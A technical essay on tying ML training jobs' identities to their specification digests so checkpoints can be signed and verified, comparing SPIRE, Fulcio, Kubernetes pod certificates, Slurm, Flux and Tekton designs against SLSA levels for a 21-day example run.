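| Who can read job names | Everyone | Whoever the company admits |
| Which issuers work | Those that Sigstore has approved | Any that the company configures |
| Who could forge a certificate or a time | Sigstore's operators | The company's administrators |
| What outside verifiers need | Nothing beyond a standard client | The company's root keys |

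It seems sensible for a company that publishes some of its models to sign checkpoints through a private instance and only the released model through the public one. The public log then contains one entry per release, added when the model's name is no longer secret.

### Signing directly with an SVID

A pod with an X.509-SVID already has a certificate and a private key, so it could sign without Fulcio. The model-signing tool accepts an ordinary certificate chain and key and still produces a Sigstore bundle, but without a log entry. The job then depends only on SPIRE, and no job names leave the company.

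The main problem is that an SVID expires after an hour by default, and without a log or a timestamp authority there is no record of when the job used it. Someone verifying the signature the next day must either reject it or ignore the expiry date. If verifiers ignore the expiry date, anyone who ever copied the key out of a pod can sign models with it indefinitely. The signer could address this by adding a timestamp from a timestamp authority, if the verifier's software checks it.

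For Sigstore signatures, the verification command in Maruseac and colleagues' article requires the expected identity and its provider, but their example for ordinary certificates requires only a root certificate. If that root is SPIRE's, a signature from any workload in the trust domain would pass, including one from the company's web servers. The verifier therefore has to read the SPIFFE ID from the certificate and compare it with the expected ID in a separate step.

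| | Certificate from Fulcio | X.509-SVID |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the key | One signature | Every connection the pod makes, as well as signing |
| Lifetime | 10 minutes | 1 hour by default, often longer |
| Evidence of when the job signed | The log or a timestamp authority | None by default |
| Chance of noticing a misused identity | The owner can monitor the logs | No log of signatures |
| What the verifier must keep | Sigstore's root and log keys | The SPIRE root certificates from the day of signing |

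Signing directly with the SVID suits short steps inside a cluster, such as an evaluation job that loads each checkpoint a few minutes after the training job writes it. The SVID is still valid then, and the evaluation job can get SPIRE's current root certificates from its own agent. For a model that will be in use longer, the pod can request a JWT-SVID with the audience "sigstore" and exchange it at Fulcio for a signing certificate. This requires the SPIRE installation to publish its token keys at an issuer address that Fulcio can reach.

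## Putting the specification digest into the identity

A platform can tie a job's identity to its specification, but no standard component does this by default. Service-account tokens can't hold the digest, because Kubernetes offers only one kind of token and standardises its claims. The SPIFFE IDs and Fulcio certificates described so far contain names and, at most, a pod's UID. A company therefore has to add a component that finds the digest of the job behind each request and writes it into the credential or into a statement that the platform signs. Most of the work is making sure the digest belongs to the pod that made the request.

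### When a digest is really bound

A credential binds a job to its specification if it meets three conditions:

- A component that the tenant cannot control computes the digest from the admitted object.
- The platform fixes the digest before it issues the credential.
- The digest reaches the verifier under a signature that the verifier can check.

If a researcher requests a digest as a token's audience, the verifier receives it under a valid signature even though nobody has compared it with the job. If the digest is in an annotation that researchers can edit, a pod may start with the correct digest and have a different one in its next certificate. A platform database that maps pod UIDs to digests doesn't help an outside verifier who can't read it, even if the database is accurate and permanent.

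The digest describes a Job, but the credential goes to a process in a pod, so the platform also has to ensure that the pod runs what the Job specifies. Admission control has to reject forged owner references, image changes to running pods and debug containers in training namespaces. It can also reject requests to open a shell in a pod. Every Kubernetes route below depends on these rules.

Admission settings normally sit in the Kubernetes API, where an account with broad permissions can edit them and switch the rules off. An option that reached beta in Kubernetes 1.37 loads webhooks and policies from files on the API server's disk. The server enforces them from start-up, and they can block changes to the admission settings in the API. An attacker then needs access to the control plane's machines to switch the rules off.

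The simplest design is to have one small platform program, called the digest service here, compute each Job's digest and store it under the Job's UID. The platform can create every Job suspended and start it once the digest is stored. The service never changes a stored digest, and a pod whose Job has no stored digest gets no credential.

### An annotation copied into the SPIFFE ID

A company that already runs SPIRE can put the digest into the SPIFFE ID without writing a SPIRE plugin:

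1. When the Job controller creates a pod, a mutating webhook follows the owner reference to the Job, asks the digest service for the digest and writes it into an annotation on the pod.
2. A validating webhook repeats the lookup and rejects the pod if the values differ. It also rejects later changes to the annotation.
3. The ClusterSPIFFEID template copies the annotation into the SPIFFE ID.

```
spiffe://{{ .TrustDomain }}/ns/{{ .PodMeta.Namespace }}/spec/{{ index .PodMeta.Annotations "provenance.example/spec-digest" }}
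```

The training pods of `run-17` would then all have the ID `spiffe://example.org/ns/pretrain/spec/9c1f...`. The annotation is on the pod and not in the Job's template, so it doesn't affect the digest. A label would be less convenient, because Kubernetes limits label values to 63 characters and a SHA-256 digest has 64 in hexadecimal. The ID has to omit the usual `sha256:` prefix, because the path of a SPIFFE ID can't contain a colon.

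This arrangement meets all three conditions as long as the validating webhook is running. If an administrator has set the webhook to "ignore" failures, the API server admits pods while the webhook is down, with whatever annotation the researcher wrote. The safe setting rejects pods during an outage, but if a GPU machine fails then, the controller can't replace its pod, and the other 63 will probably sit idle until the webhook returns.

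Fulcio copies a SPIFFE ID unchanged into the signing certificate, so the digest in the ID also appears in the certificate. The drawback is that the SAN changes whenever anyone edits the specification.

### A claim that SPIRE adds

SPIRE's server can call a CredentialComposer plugin to add information to an SVID just before signing it. The standard allows such additions. IETF's *DCR with Trusted Issuer Credentials* (2025), an individual draft, describes JWT-SVIDs as having a minimal set of claims that an issuer can extend, for example with metadata from workload attestation.

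A plugin that adds the digest needs to know which job is asking. According to the interface documentation on pkg.go.dev, it receives very little:

| Type of SVID | What the plugin receives | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| JWT-SVID | The SPIFFE ID and the current claims | More claims |
| X.509-SVID | The SPIFFE ID, the public key and the current certificate fields | More certificate extensions |

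The plugin doesn't receive the pod, the registration entry or the process selectors that the agent has just collected. SPIRE's default ID template gives every "trainer" pod the same ID, so the plugin can't determine which digest to add. **A SPIRE plugin can add the right digest only if the SPIFFE ID already identifies the pod or the job.** The template therefore has to include the pod's UID in the ID. The plugin can then extract the UID, find the pod's Job and get the digest from the digest service.

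If the digest lookup fails, the plugin should return an error for training pods. When the plugin's response contains no attributes, the server uses the original ones, so an empty response would produce a normal-looking SVID with no digest. The plugin should leave all other IDs alone so that an outage of the digest service doesn't stop the company's web servers from getting SVIDs.

Some commercial issuers have this function built in, which saves writing a plugin. SPIRL's *JWT SVID Custom Claims* describes a per-cluster template that maps claim names to attributes and can't override public claims such as the subject. If the template takes the digest from a pod's label, the platform still needs admission rules to protect that label.

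Fulcio drops the new claim if its administrator has configured SPIRE as an ordinary SPIFFE issuer.

### A pod-certificate signer that looks up the job

A company without SPIRE can write its own signer for Kubernetes pod certificates. The request that Kubernetes sends to such a signer identifies the pod, but contains nothing about the image, the arguments or the owning job. The signer has to look these up:

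1. It reads the pod from the API server and compares the UID with the one in the request.
2. It follows the owner reference to the Job, and from there to the JobSet if there is one.
3. It compares the training container's image, command and arguments with the template, and denies the request if they differ.
4. It gets the digest from the digest service and writes it into a certificate extension. The SAN can remain `spiffe://example.org/ns/pretrain/sa/trainer`.

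Nobody can edit a request after the kubelet has created it, so the pod UID that the signer reads is the one the API server checked. The kubelet creates a new request each time a certificate is due for renewal, so the signer can repeat its checks and refuse to renew if someone has changed the pod's image. The old certificate works until it expires, and until then the kubelet only logs the error. With 24-hour certificates, the example run needs at least 1,344 of them (64 pods for 21 days), which is a small load.

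A signer can also report that it failed to issue a certificate, but the kubelet treats that failure as permanent, just like a denial, and the pod won't start. If the digest service is briefly unavailable, it seems better for the signer to leave the request open and retry.

Tinycert, the sample project from the Kubernetes announcement, is a reasonable base for such a signer, though the Kubernetes project says it is not a full production solution. The company would have to add the lookup and the extension.

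Fulcio accepts only tokens, so a pod certificate can't go through it. The job can instead sign directly with the certificate's key, which requires a separate timestamp, or use the certificate to identify itself to a signing service. For checks inside the cluster, the certificate's signer can publish its root certificates as a ClusterTrustBundle, an object that other pods can mount as a file.

### A private Fulcio that copies the digest

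Fulcio can't compute a specification digest, but it can move one from a token into a certificate. The administrator of a private instance registers the token's issuer under the type `ci-provider`, which Sigstore designed for build services, and writes a template for each certificate field:

```yaml
oidc-issuers:
  https://spire.example:
    issuer-url: https://spire.example
    client-id: sigstore
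    type: ci-provider
    ci-provider: training-job
ci-issuer-metadata:
  training-job:
    subject-alternative-name-template: "https://train.example/{{ .namespace }}/{{ .service_account }}"
    extension-templates:
      build-config-digest: "{{ .spec_digest }}"
      run-invocation-uri: "https://train.example/jobs/{{ .job_uid }}"
```

The names in double braces are claims, which the SPIRE plugin would add to the JWT-SVID. Fulcio has a fixed list of extensions, and the closest match for a specification digest is the build instructions digest. The company should document this use, because a verifier who knows the field from GitHub will expect a git commit there.

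The certificate is only as reliable as the token, because if a tenant could write the `spec_digest` claim, Fulcio would copy the tenant's value and sign it. The company could replace SPIRE with its own small OIDC issuer, for example in the launcher that submits jobs, as long as the issuer takes the digest from the digest service and not from the request.

### Job descriptions signed by their submitter

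Flux, a job scheduler from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, approaches the problem from the other end and has the user sign the job. Its scheduler runs without administrator rights, so something else has to confirm that a user really asked for a job before the system starts it under that user's account. The design in Grondona, in *15/Independent Minister of Privilege for Flux*, works like this:

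1. The user's client puts the job description, the user ID, a time limit and the intended recipient into a request called J, and signs all of it.
2. The scheduler assigns nodes to the job and passes J on to them.
3. On each node, a small program with root privileges, the IMP, checks the signature, the recipient and the time limit. It then switches to the user's account and normally starts a program called the job shell.
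4. The job shell checks J again, because it can't be sure that its caller did, and starts the tasks that J describes.

The signature covers the program, its arguments, the working directory and the environment variables, so not even the scheduler's owner can forge a request.

Garlick's *39/Flux Security Signature* specifies the signature format. The client computes a SHA-256 digest of the request and passes it to MUNGE, an authentication service that many supercomputers already run. MUNGE returns a credential that contains the digest and the user's ID. To check a request, the IMP decodes the credential, recomputes the digest and compares the two. MUNGE normally reports an error if a credential has expired or if someone has already decoded it on the same machine. Flux ignores both errors because a job can wait in the queue for days and several programs on a node need to check the request.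 It applies the site's own time limit instead.

Flux protects users from a dishonest scheduler, whereas the company in the example is worried about its own researchers. The design still meets two of the conditions for binding. The researcher writes J, but the IMP computes the digest of the description it is about to run, and the researcher can't alter the IMP. An outside verifier can't use the signature because MUNGE relies on a secret key that all the nodes share. Only a machine with that key can check a credential, and anyone who has the key can forge one. For outside verification, the platform would have to copy the digest into a provenance statement with a public-key signature. Flux lets sites choose the signing mechanism, so J itself could also have a public-key signature.

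The two documents differ on what J contains. Grondona lists a unique ID, a recipient and a set of permitted resources, while Garlick requires only a version, a mechanism and a user ID alongside the job description. Both documents still have the status "raw", but Flux Framework's *flux-security* calls the signing library and the IMP a required companion for production systems with several users. Administrators should check that such a system doesn't accept the mechanism "none", which is meant for testing and single-user installations and whose signature is just the word "none".

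A hash of J as it stands would also be a poor specification digest, because the job description includes the environment. Two researchers who submit the same command from differently configured shells would get different digests.

Researchers could sign the Job files they submit to a Kubernetes launcher in the same way, which would tie each job to a person. However, the signature check can fail if the cluster changes a file after it is signed. This happens with Tekton's *Trusted Resources*, an alpha feature that verifies signed build definitions before a run and stops the run if the check fails. When somebody stores a signed definition in the cluster, a mutating webhook fills in missing defaults and the signature no longer matches, so Tekton tells authors to write out every default beforehand. A launcher can avoid this by checking the signature on the submitted file before passing the file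 to the API server.

### Checks at submission in Slurm

Slurm has no admission control, so a `job_submit` plugin in its controller has to do this work. The command `sbatch` sends the controller the text of the script and the options that the researcher set. The plugin can read, change or reject them before the job enters the queue. For a partition that trains models, it should do the following:

- **Require a script.** Researchers can also start a job with `srun` or `salloc`, and then the controller receives no script to hash.
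- **Hash more than the script.** The digest should cover the arguments, the working directory and the environment. By default `sbatch` copies the researcher's environment variables into the job, and a variable such as `PYTHONPATH` can change which code Python loads.
- **Store the digest where the researcher can't edit it.** The ordinary comment field is unsuitable, but Slurm has a separate comment field for administrators.
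- **Check later changes too.** Researchers can alter some fields of a waiting job with `scontrol update`, and the plugin has a separate function for such requests.

The controller waits for the plugin to finish, so the plugin should hash only this small amount of text and not the datasets, which their manifests cover.

The plugin doesn't run for job steps, the programs that a script starts with `srun` inside a job. Slurm can filter job steps on the submitting side, but that filter runs in the researcher's own process, so the researcher can bypass it. The digest therefore covers the script that started the job, not everything that ran afterwards.

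To put the digest into each Slurm job's identity, the platform can register the job with SPIRE under an ID that contains its Slurm job ID. A CredentialComposer plugin then looks up the digest in Slurm's records, as it would look up a pod's Job on Kubernetes.

### Who could forge the digest, and what each route costs

Administrators of the control plane can defeat all of these arrangements. The table lists who else could do so:

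| Route | Who else could forge the digest | What the company has to build or run |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation copied into a SPIFFE ID | Anyone who can edit the webhooks or create SPIRE registration entries | Two webhooks and an ID template |
| Claim that SPIRE adds | SPIRE's administrators | A plugin that all SVIDs pass through |
| Pod-certificate signer | Any program with permission to sign under the signer's name, including through a wildcard | A certificate authority |
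| Private Fulcio | Whoever controls the token's issuer, and Fulcio's administrators | A private Sigstore and an issuer that adds the claim |
| Request signed by the submitter, as in Flux | Anyone with the shared MUNGE key | A second signature for outside verifiers |
| Slurm plugin | Anyone who can edit the administrators' comment | A plugin and a lookup by job ID |

### Two precedents from build systems

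GitHub Actions already binds identities to definitions on a large scale. A GitHub workflow is a file in a repository that describes one or more jobs, and a reusable workflow is one that other workflows can call. GitHub puts the repository path and Git ref of the file that defines a job into the job's token, in a claim called `job_workflow_ref`. Sigstore gives the example `octo-org/octo-automation/.github/workflows/oidc.yml@refs/heads/main`. Fulcio adds `https://github.com/` to the front of this value to form the SAN. A caller can choose which workflow to call, but can't get this name for a job defined in another file.

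Sigstore chose this claim so that teams can share verification rules. Several workflows may call the same reusable workflow with slightly different permissions or inputs, and one rule covers them all. The repository's name would have been too broad because it could apply to any job in the repository, perhaps even one from a pull request.

The name ends in a branch, and a branch can move to new code. GitHub's tokens therefore also contain the reusable workflow's commit in the `job_workflow_sha` claim. Fulcio copies this claim into a certificate extension, so a verifier can accept whatever is on the main branch or require a specific commit.

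A platform team could offer a training definition in the same way. The definition would pin the image and the command, and each research team would supply only its settings and a data manifest. A verifier would then need only one name for all the teams. How much a verifier can learn from that name depends on what callers may change, since GitHub's token doesn't contain the inputs they pass. If the shared definition runs any script the caller chooses, the verifier learns almost nothing about the code from the name.

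The other precedent is Tekton's proposal TEP-0089, which would give each run on Kubernetes its own identity. Tekton's controller would create a pod for a run and then register the pod with the SPIRE server. After the run's steps finished, a Tekton program in the pod would request an X.509-SVID, sign the run's results, and store the signatures and certificate with the results. Because the controller creates the pod itself, it doesn't have to follow an owner reference to identify the pod's run. A training launcher could register pods the same way and put the specification digest into each SPIFFE ID.

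Tekton's documentation marks the feature as "not yet functional". It lists four phases, of which the SPIRE client is done, the configuration is in progress, and result signing and verification by Chains are still to come. The release notes for Tekton 0.47.0 already mention SPIRE work under this proposal, so the page may be out of date. Anyone who plans to depend on the feature should test it first.

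The design has two weaknesses that a training platform would inherit. The controller needs permission to create any registration entry, and the sample entry for the controller itself matches on a namespace, a label and a service account. Anyone who can start a pod under that account can add the label, and could then register any identity in the trust domain. Also, the signature protects results from people who edit them after the run, but the tenant's own steps can still report a false output digest. (The sample commands contain an error as well. They create a group of nodes called `allnodes` and then refer to it as `allnode`.)

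### Stable names and changing digests

A SAN should stay the same between runs, but the specification digest changes with every edit to the learning rate. There are two ways to keep the SAN stable.

| | Stable SAN, digest in an extension | Stable signer, digest in its statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the signing key | The job | A platform service |
| What the verifier's rule contains | The team's account and the accepted digests | The service's name and the accepted digests |
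| How much of the specification it can hold | The digest | The digest and the full text |
| Extra work for the verifier | Reading a certificate field that basic checks ignore | Comparing fields in the provenance statement, as SLSA already expects |

GitHub's certificates follow the extension pattern. Tekton follows the other pattern, since Chains signs the provenance statements for all runs and each statement contains the details of its run.

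The statement is probably the better place for the digest at most companies. It can contain the whole specification, so a verifier who finds an unexpected digest can read what the job ran. It also works without changes to SPIRE or Fulcio. The extension suits jobs that have to sign their own files. It also puts the digest into Fulcio's certificate log, where a monitor can compare each new certificate with the list of approved specifications.

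### The complete route for `run-17`

The example run can use SPIRE, a CredentialComposer plugin and the private Fulcio configured above. On the first day, worker 0 finishes a checkpoint, and the digest gets from the Job to the signature as follows:

1. The researcher submits `run-17`. Admission control replaces the image tag with a digest and stores the Job as suspended, with the UID `4d7a...`.
2. The digest service reads the stored Job and its ConfigMap, computes the digest `9c1f...` and records it under the Job's UID. The platform then starts the Job.
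3. The Job controller creates the pods. Worker 0's pod has the UID `38fa...`, and SPIRE registers it as `spiffe://example.org/ns/pretrain/pod/38fa...`. The administrator has excluded the namespace from SPIRE's default template.
4. Worker 0 hashes the checkpoint files and asks its SPIRE agent for a JWT-SVID with the audience "sigstore".
5. The SPIRE server passes the SPIFFE ID and the standard claims to the plugin. The plugin finds the pod, its Job and the recorded digest, and adds four claims.
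6. Worker 0 exchanges the token at Fulcio, signs the file list and sends the signature to the company's private log.

The token has this final set of claims:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://spire.example",
  "sub": "spiffe://example.org/ns/pretrain/pod/38fa...",
  "aud": ["sigstore"],
  "iat": 1790812800,
  "exp": 1790813100,
  "namespace": "pretrain",
  "service_account": "trainer",
  "job_uid": "4d7a...",
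  "spec_digest": "sha256:9c1f..."
}
```

| Claim | Who wrote it | Could the researcher have chosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | SPIRE, from its configuration | No |
| `sub` | SPIRE, from the pod's UID | No |
| `aud` | The program in the pod | Yes, but Fulcio accepts only "sigstore" |
| `iat`, `exp` | SPIRE | Only by choosing when to ask |
| `namespace`, `service_account` | The plugin, from the pod | Yes, among the accounts they can use |
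| `job_uid` | The plugin, from the owner reference that admission control protects | No |
| `spec_digest` | The plugin, from the digest service | Only by submitting a job with that specification |

Fulcio leaves out the pod's UID and puts the other identifying values into these certificate fields:

```
X509v3 Subject Alternative Name: critical
    URI:https://train.example/pretrain/trainer
1.3.6.1.4.1.57264.1.8:  https://spire.example
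1.3.6.1.4.1.57264.1.19: sha256:9c1f...
1.3.6.1.4.1.57264.1.21: https://train.example/jobs/4d7a...
```

The SAN is the same for every job that runs as "trainer". Field 19 holds the specification digest, and field 21 identifies the run.

On the ninth day, one of the three researchers tries to sign altered weights. A pod they create by hand has no Job, so the plugin returns an error and the pod gets no token. If they submit the altered code as a proper Job, the platform gives that Job its own digest, and the certificate differs from the real ones in field 19. A verifier with the expected digest rejects the file. If they resubmit the original specification, the digest matches but the Job's UID in field 21 does not.

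The researcher could still succeed from inside one of the 64 real pods. A process there can request a token with the correct digest and use it to sign any file. Blocking shells and debug containers makes this harder, but the training program also runs in the pod, and it loads data and settings that the researcher supplied. As long as the signing key is in the pod, the digest is evidence that the signing process belonged to a particular job, but not that the job's training code produced the file.

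## Choosing who signs, and signing through a run of weeks

Moving the signing key from the training pod to a platform service prevents the tenant from accessing it, but the service doesn't train the model, so it needs some other way to determine which files the job produced. Over a 21-day run, machines also fail, tokens expire hundreds of times, and SPIRE or Fulcio may well be down at some point when a checkpoint is ready.

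### Three possible signers

The job can sign its checkpoints with its own identity, as `run-17` has done so far. A signing service in the control plane can instead sign a statement about what it observed, using a credential that tenants can't reach. In a split design, the control plane signs the specification digest and the Job's UID, the job signs the hashes of its checkpoints, and the verifier joins the two signed statements.

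These designs differ in whether they meet a SLSA rule that applies from level 3. Under that rule, the secret material that authenticates a provenance statement "MUST NOT be accessible to the environment running the user-defined build steps". In keyless signing, the secret material has to include the token as well as the one-use key, because anyone with the token can exchange it for a certificate.

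| Design | Who can reach the signing credential | Source of the file hashes | Highest SLSA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job signs, certificate names only the account | The tenant's code | The training program | L1 |
| Job signs, certificate contains the specification digest | The tenant's code | The training program | L2 |
| Signing service | Administrators | The job's report, or the files themselves | L3 |
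| Split | The tenant's code, for the hashes only | The training program | L2, or L3 if the control plane also signs the hashes |

These are upper limits, since a platform must also meet SLSA's other requirements, such as isolation between jobs.

Level 2 requires the control plane to generate the statement, so a training program that writes its own statement and signs it as "trainer" reaches only level 1. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes a similar attack that level 2 should prevent, in which an attacker controls the machine that generates the provenance and makes the provenance name the wrong source repository.

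GitHub signs inside the job and still claims L2, according to GitHub's *Artifact attestations*. Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations* explains why this is reasonable. GitHub's verification command compares the expected values with the certificate's fields instead of relying on the signed statement. Fulcio copied those fields from the job's token, and the job can't change them, so the certificate is in effect the provenance statement. The same argument applies to a training job whose certificate contains the specification digest.

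This reasoning applies only to what is in the certificate. GitHub's certificates omit the inputs that people pass to a workflow, so an attacker could use an input to change a build, and investigators would have no reliable record of it. A specification digest does cover the job's arguments, but the verifier still needs a trustworthy copy of the specification to learn what they were.

To reach L3, GitHub users have to move signing out of the build job, for example into a reusable workflow, which runs on a separate virtual machine. Engineer in Tokyo says this makes it harder to pass files between jobs but considers the extra security worth it.

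### A signing service that observes the job

Tekton Chains works this way in keyless mode. According to Tekton's *Sigstore*, the controller requests an identity token for itself from the cluster and exchanges it at Fulcio for a certificate. The certificate therefore names Chains, and the build steps never handle the token or the key.

An observing signer can record much more than a digest. Wadhwa's *Tekton* prints the provenance statement for a 2021 release of Chains, and the statement contains the image and full script of every step. This detail is useful for a training job, but it can also expose confidential information. If an administrator turns on logging, Chains sends its entries to the public Rekor log unless the administrator sets another address.

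Chains signs only after a run has finished, so it would leave all the intermediate checkpoints of a 21-day job unsigned. A signing service for `run-17` has to work during the run:

1. Worker 0 hashes a checkpoint and sends the root hash to the service, together with a service-account token whose audience is the service.
2. The service asks the API server to check the token, which also confirms that the pod still exists.
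3. The service takes the pod's UID from the token, finds the Job that owns the pod, and gets the specification digest that the platform recorded for that Job.
4. It writes a provenance statement with the root hash, the full specification and the Job's UID, and signs it under its own identity.
5. It returns the signed bundle, and worker 0 saves the bundle next to the checkpoint.

The service could also use SPIRE's Broker API to sign under the Job's identity instead of its own.

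In step 1 the tenant's code supplies the root hash. SLSA permits this because a verifier will still reject a statement whose other fields are wrong. That check catches a researcher who starts a pod with a different image, but not a process inside a real `run-17` pod that reports the hash of altered weights, because that statement contains the expected specification.

The service could read the files and hash them itself. At 33 minutes per checkpoint, this would keep one machine busy for 140 of the run's 504 hours, which is manageable, but it would add only limited protection. If other pods can write to the checkpoint volume, somebody can replace a file before the service reads it, and the service will sign the replacement. Even if only the job's own pods can write there, a process in one of them can write arbitrary data. It seems better to accept the job's hashes and spend the effort on restricting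 writes to the volume and keeping people out of the pods.

Other reported values need more caution. At L2, SLSA also lets the tenant fill in the list of dependencies if the platform documents this. Tekton has an example step that prints a repository address and a commit hash without fetching the code, and Chains records them as an input. A data loader could report the wrong dataset in the same way. The service should take the dataset's digest from the specification and put anything else the job reports in a separate field, marked as the tenant's claim.

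The service can also refuse requests that an ordinary certificate authority would grant. It can reject a second checkpoint for the same training step until someone has looked at it, and it can reject any checkpoint that arrives after the Job has finished.

The main disadvantage is that a single identity now signs for every job. Anyone who can start a pod under the service's account can issue a false statement for any model in the company, so the service needs its own namespace, which only administrators can use. The service also has to be running whenever a job needs a signature.

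### Splitting the signature

In the split design, the control plane signs only one statement, when it starts the Job. The statement contains the full specification, its digest `9c1f...`, and the Job's UID, `4d7a...`. The job signs a manifest for each of its 252 checkpoints, and a verifier checks that the manifest and the statement contain the same UID.

The job's certificate has to contain the Job's UID. If the training program only writes `4d7a...` into its manifest and signs as "trainer", any of the three researchers can start another pod and write the same value. The split design still needs the private Fulcio or another issuer that adds the UID, so it saves less work than it seems to.

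It isn't obvious which SLSA level the pair of documents meets. Even at L1, a provenance statement must identify the output by its digest, and a statement made at the start of the run can't, because no output exists yet. The job's manifests supply the digests, but they are signed with a key that the tenant's code can access, so a strict reader would put the pair at L2. To reach L3, the control plane could sign a closing statement that lists the manifests it received from the job. A company willing to build that could just as well run the signing service from the beginning.

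The split design fits best where the control plane can't stay involved. A company that rents GPUs from several providers could sign each specification centrally and let the jobs sign their own files in each data centre, as long as each cluster's identities contain the Job's UID.

### The case for letting the job sign

A serious objection to the signing service is that it adds little. Only the job ever holds the weights in memory, and it can hash them before they reach a shared disk. The service gets its hashes from the training program, which would otherwise sign them itself, so both designs rely on that program to name the right files. Both therefore fail if an attacker takes over a process in a real pod.

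Job signing also limits the damage from a break-in. An attacker who steals a job's token can sign only as that job, whereas one who steals the signing service's token can sign for every model. With job signing, nobody has to run that service or answer a page when it fails at night. *Engineer in Tokyo* stresses that GitHub's version is easy to use, since it takes one extra step in a workflow file, and says this matters because easy tools get adopted. A company that never finishes building its signing service has less protection than one whose jobs sign for themselves.

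I think this argument succeeds for most purposes when the certificate contains the specification digest, and it would succeed for nearly all of them if tokens and keys also stayed in the pod.

SLSA (2026) describes an attack on the TanStack project in which malicious code inside a release job took the job's token and published packages whose provenance still named the correct repository and workflow. Fulcio's ten-minute certificates limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but as Engineer in Tokyo points out, a thief who uses the key elsewhere also leaves less evidence. With a signing service, each signature requires a request that the platform can log or refuse.

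A company that mainly worries about its own researchers should probably run the service. For a small team whose members trust each other, job signing with the digest in the certificate is enough to catch mistakes and most outside interference.

### Tokens and signatures over 21 days

The kubelet replaces a one-hour token every 48 minutes. Over 504 hours, that is 630 refreshes per pod and 40,320 for all 64 pods, or one every 45 seconds. The template also gives every pod the ten-minute signing token, although only worker 0 signs. That token needs six times as many refreshes, 241,920 in all. This is eight small requests a minute, which should not overload an API server.

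The job needs the signing token only 252 times, and the signing program should read the token file immediately before each exchange, when the token has at least two minutes left. Kubernetes suggests that a program can often reload its token on a schedule, such as every five minutes, but this doesn't work for a ten-minute token. The token may already be eight minutes old when the program reads it, so five minutes later the program would be holding a token that had expired three minutes earlier.

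The alternative to 252 signatures is a single one at the end:

| | One signature per checkpoint | One signature at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates and log entries | 252 | 1 |
| Hashing, spread over 64 pods | About 2.2 hours in total, in the background | About half a minute |
| Checkpoints that other jobs can verify during the run | All | None |
| Evidence of when each checkpoint existed | A signed time for each | None before the last day |
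| If signing fails once | The next checkpoint follows in two hours | The finished model has no signature |

Signing every checkpoint is useful because a training job loads a checkpoint each time it restarts and can verify the signature first. If somebody alters a checkpoint on the ninth day and the job resumes from it, the final model will descend from the altered weights, but a single signature made on the last day will still be valid. GitHub advises against signing frequent builds that exist only for automated testing because a signature is useless if nobody verifies it, but that reason doesn't apply to checkpoints that the job verifies when it restarts.

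Two hours of hashing is about 0.4% of the run, and the workers can do it while training continues. Signing every checkpoint is therefore worth doing for a run of this size. For thousands of short fine-tuning jobs that never restart, one signature at the end makes more sense.

### Linking each checkpoint to the last

Separate signatures don't reveal whether a checkpoint is missing or where an extra one came from. The signer can fix this by including in each manifest a digest of the manifest before it:

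m_k = SHA-256(JCS({"job": u, "step": s_k, "files": r_k, "previous": m_{k−1}}))

Here u is the Job's UID, s_k the training step, and r_k the root hash of the files in checkpoint k. The starting value m_0 is the digest of the initial weights, or the specification digest if training starts from random weights. Changing or removing any checkpoint changes every later value, so the last digest, m_252, fixes the whole series. The manifests are small, so the company can keep them all even if it deletes most of the checkpoints.

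Suppose somebody replaces the files of checkpoint 103 on the ninth day, and a machine fails before the job writes checkpoint 104. The job resumes from the altered files. If the program copies m_103 from the old manifest into the new one, the chain shows no sign of the change. To detect it, the program must hash the checkpoint it loads and compare the result with the signed manifest. This takes another half a minute across the 64 pods, and the code that does it belongs in the pinned image.

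SLSA's isolation rules at L3 also support checking a checkpoint when it is loaded. Under these rules, one build must not be able to put a false entry into a cache that another build uses, and a checkpoint on a shared volume is very similar to a cache entry. Giving each job its own volume would meet the rule more directly, but the check on loading also catches disk errors.

A chain can legitimately branch. If the loss jumps after checkpoint 140, a researcher may resume from 135, so checkpoint 135 has two successors. A verifier starts from the released model and follows the "previous" values back to the beginning, so it skips abandoned branches. An unexplained branch is worth investigating, because a process that signs altered weights from inside a real pod would create one too.

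The chain also makes it possible to change settings cleanly during a run. Kubernetes doesn't allow edits to the command in a Job's template, so a researcher who wants a lower learning rate can submit a new Job that continues from the last checkpoint. The new Job has its own specification digest, and its first manifest names the old Job's last one. The record then contains both digests and the step where the settings changed, which is close to what L3 requires for interactions with a running build.

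The program can link any two sets of files, so a chain is not evidence that training turned one checkpoint into the next. An auditor with enough hardware could repeat one two-hour segment, which takes 1,024 GPU-hours, and check whether the loss and weights come out about the same.

### Restarts and sharded checkpoints

When a machine fails, the controller starts a replacement pod with the same index but a new UID, which appears in the new pod's tokens. Most large training programs can't continue with 63 of 64 workers, so one failure usually restarts them all. If the platform replaces every pod after each of six failures, the run will have used 448 pods. The manifest should refer to the Job so that verifiers don't have to keep a list of 448 UIDs.

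Which object counts as "the Job" depends on the setup:

| Event | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| A container restarts inside its pod | Nothing in the identity | Pod UID, Job UID, specification digest |
| The Job controller replaces a pod | Pod UID | Job UID, specification digest |
| JobSet recreates its Jobs after a failure | Pod UIDs and child Job UIDs | JobSet UID, specification digest |
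| The researcher resubmits a failed job | All the UIDs | Specification digest |

When a run uses JobSet, the platform must put the JobSet's UID into the certificate, because the child Jobs' UIDs change at every restart. After a resubmission, only the digest and the chain connect the two parts of the run.

A checkpoint of this size is normally sharded, so each worker writes its own part. If each of the 512 GPUs writes one file, a 2-terabyte checkpoint consists of 512 files of about 4 gigabytes each. Every pod could sign its own files, but this would produce 16,128 signatures over the run and lose the protection that a single manifest gives against mixed checkpoints.

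Having worker 0 sign for everyone is simpler. Each worker hashes its shards as it writes them and sends the hashes to worker 0 over the existing training network. Worker 0 waits until it has all 512, then builds and signs the manifest. If a hash is missing, worker 0 must not sign, because a verifier might then accept an incomplete checkpoint. Worker 0 cannot check the other workers' hashes without reading their files, but all the workers run the same program, and SLSA counts them as one build environment.

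The signer should be whichever pod currently has index 0. If it were tied to a particular pod UID, signing would stop at the first restart. In rare cases two pods with index 0 can run at once, for example when a machine loses its network connection and the controller has already started a replacement. Both may then sign a checkpoint for the same step. If the files differ, the chain appears to branch, and the program should resume from only one of them.

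### When SPIRE or Fulcio is unreachable

A failed signature shouldn't stop a training job on 512 GPUs. The job can keep the manifest, continue training and try to sign again later. It should still hash the files immediately, because a hash computed later would cover whatever was on the disk by then.

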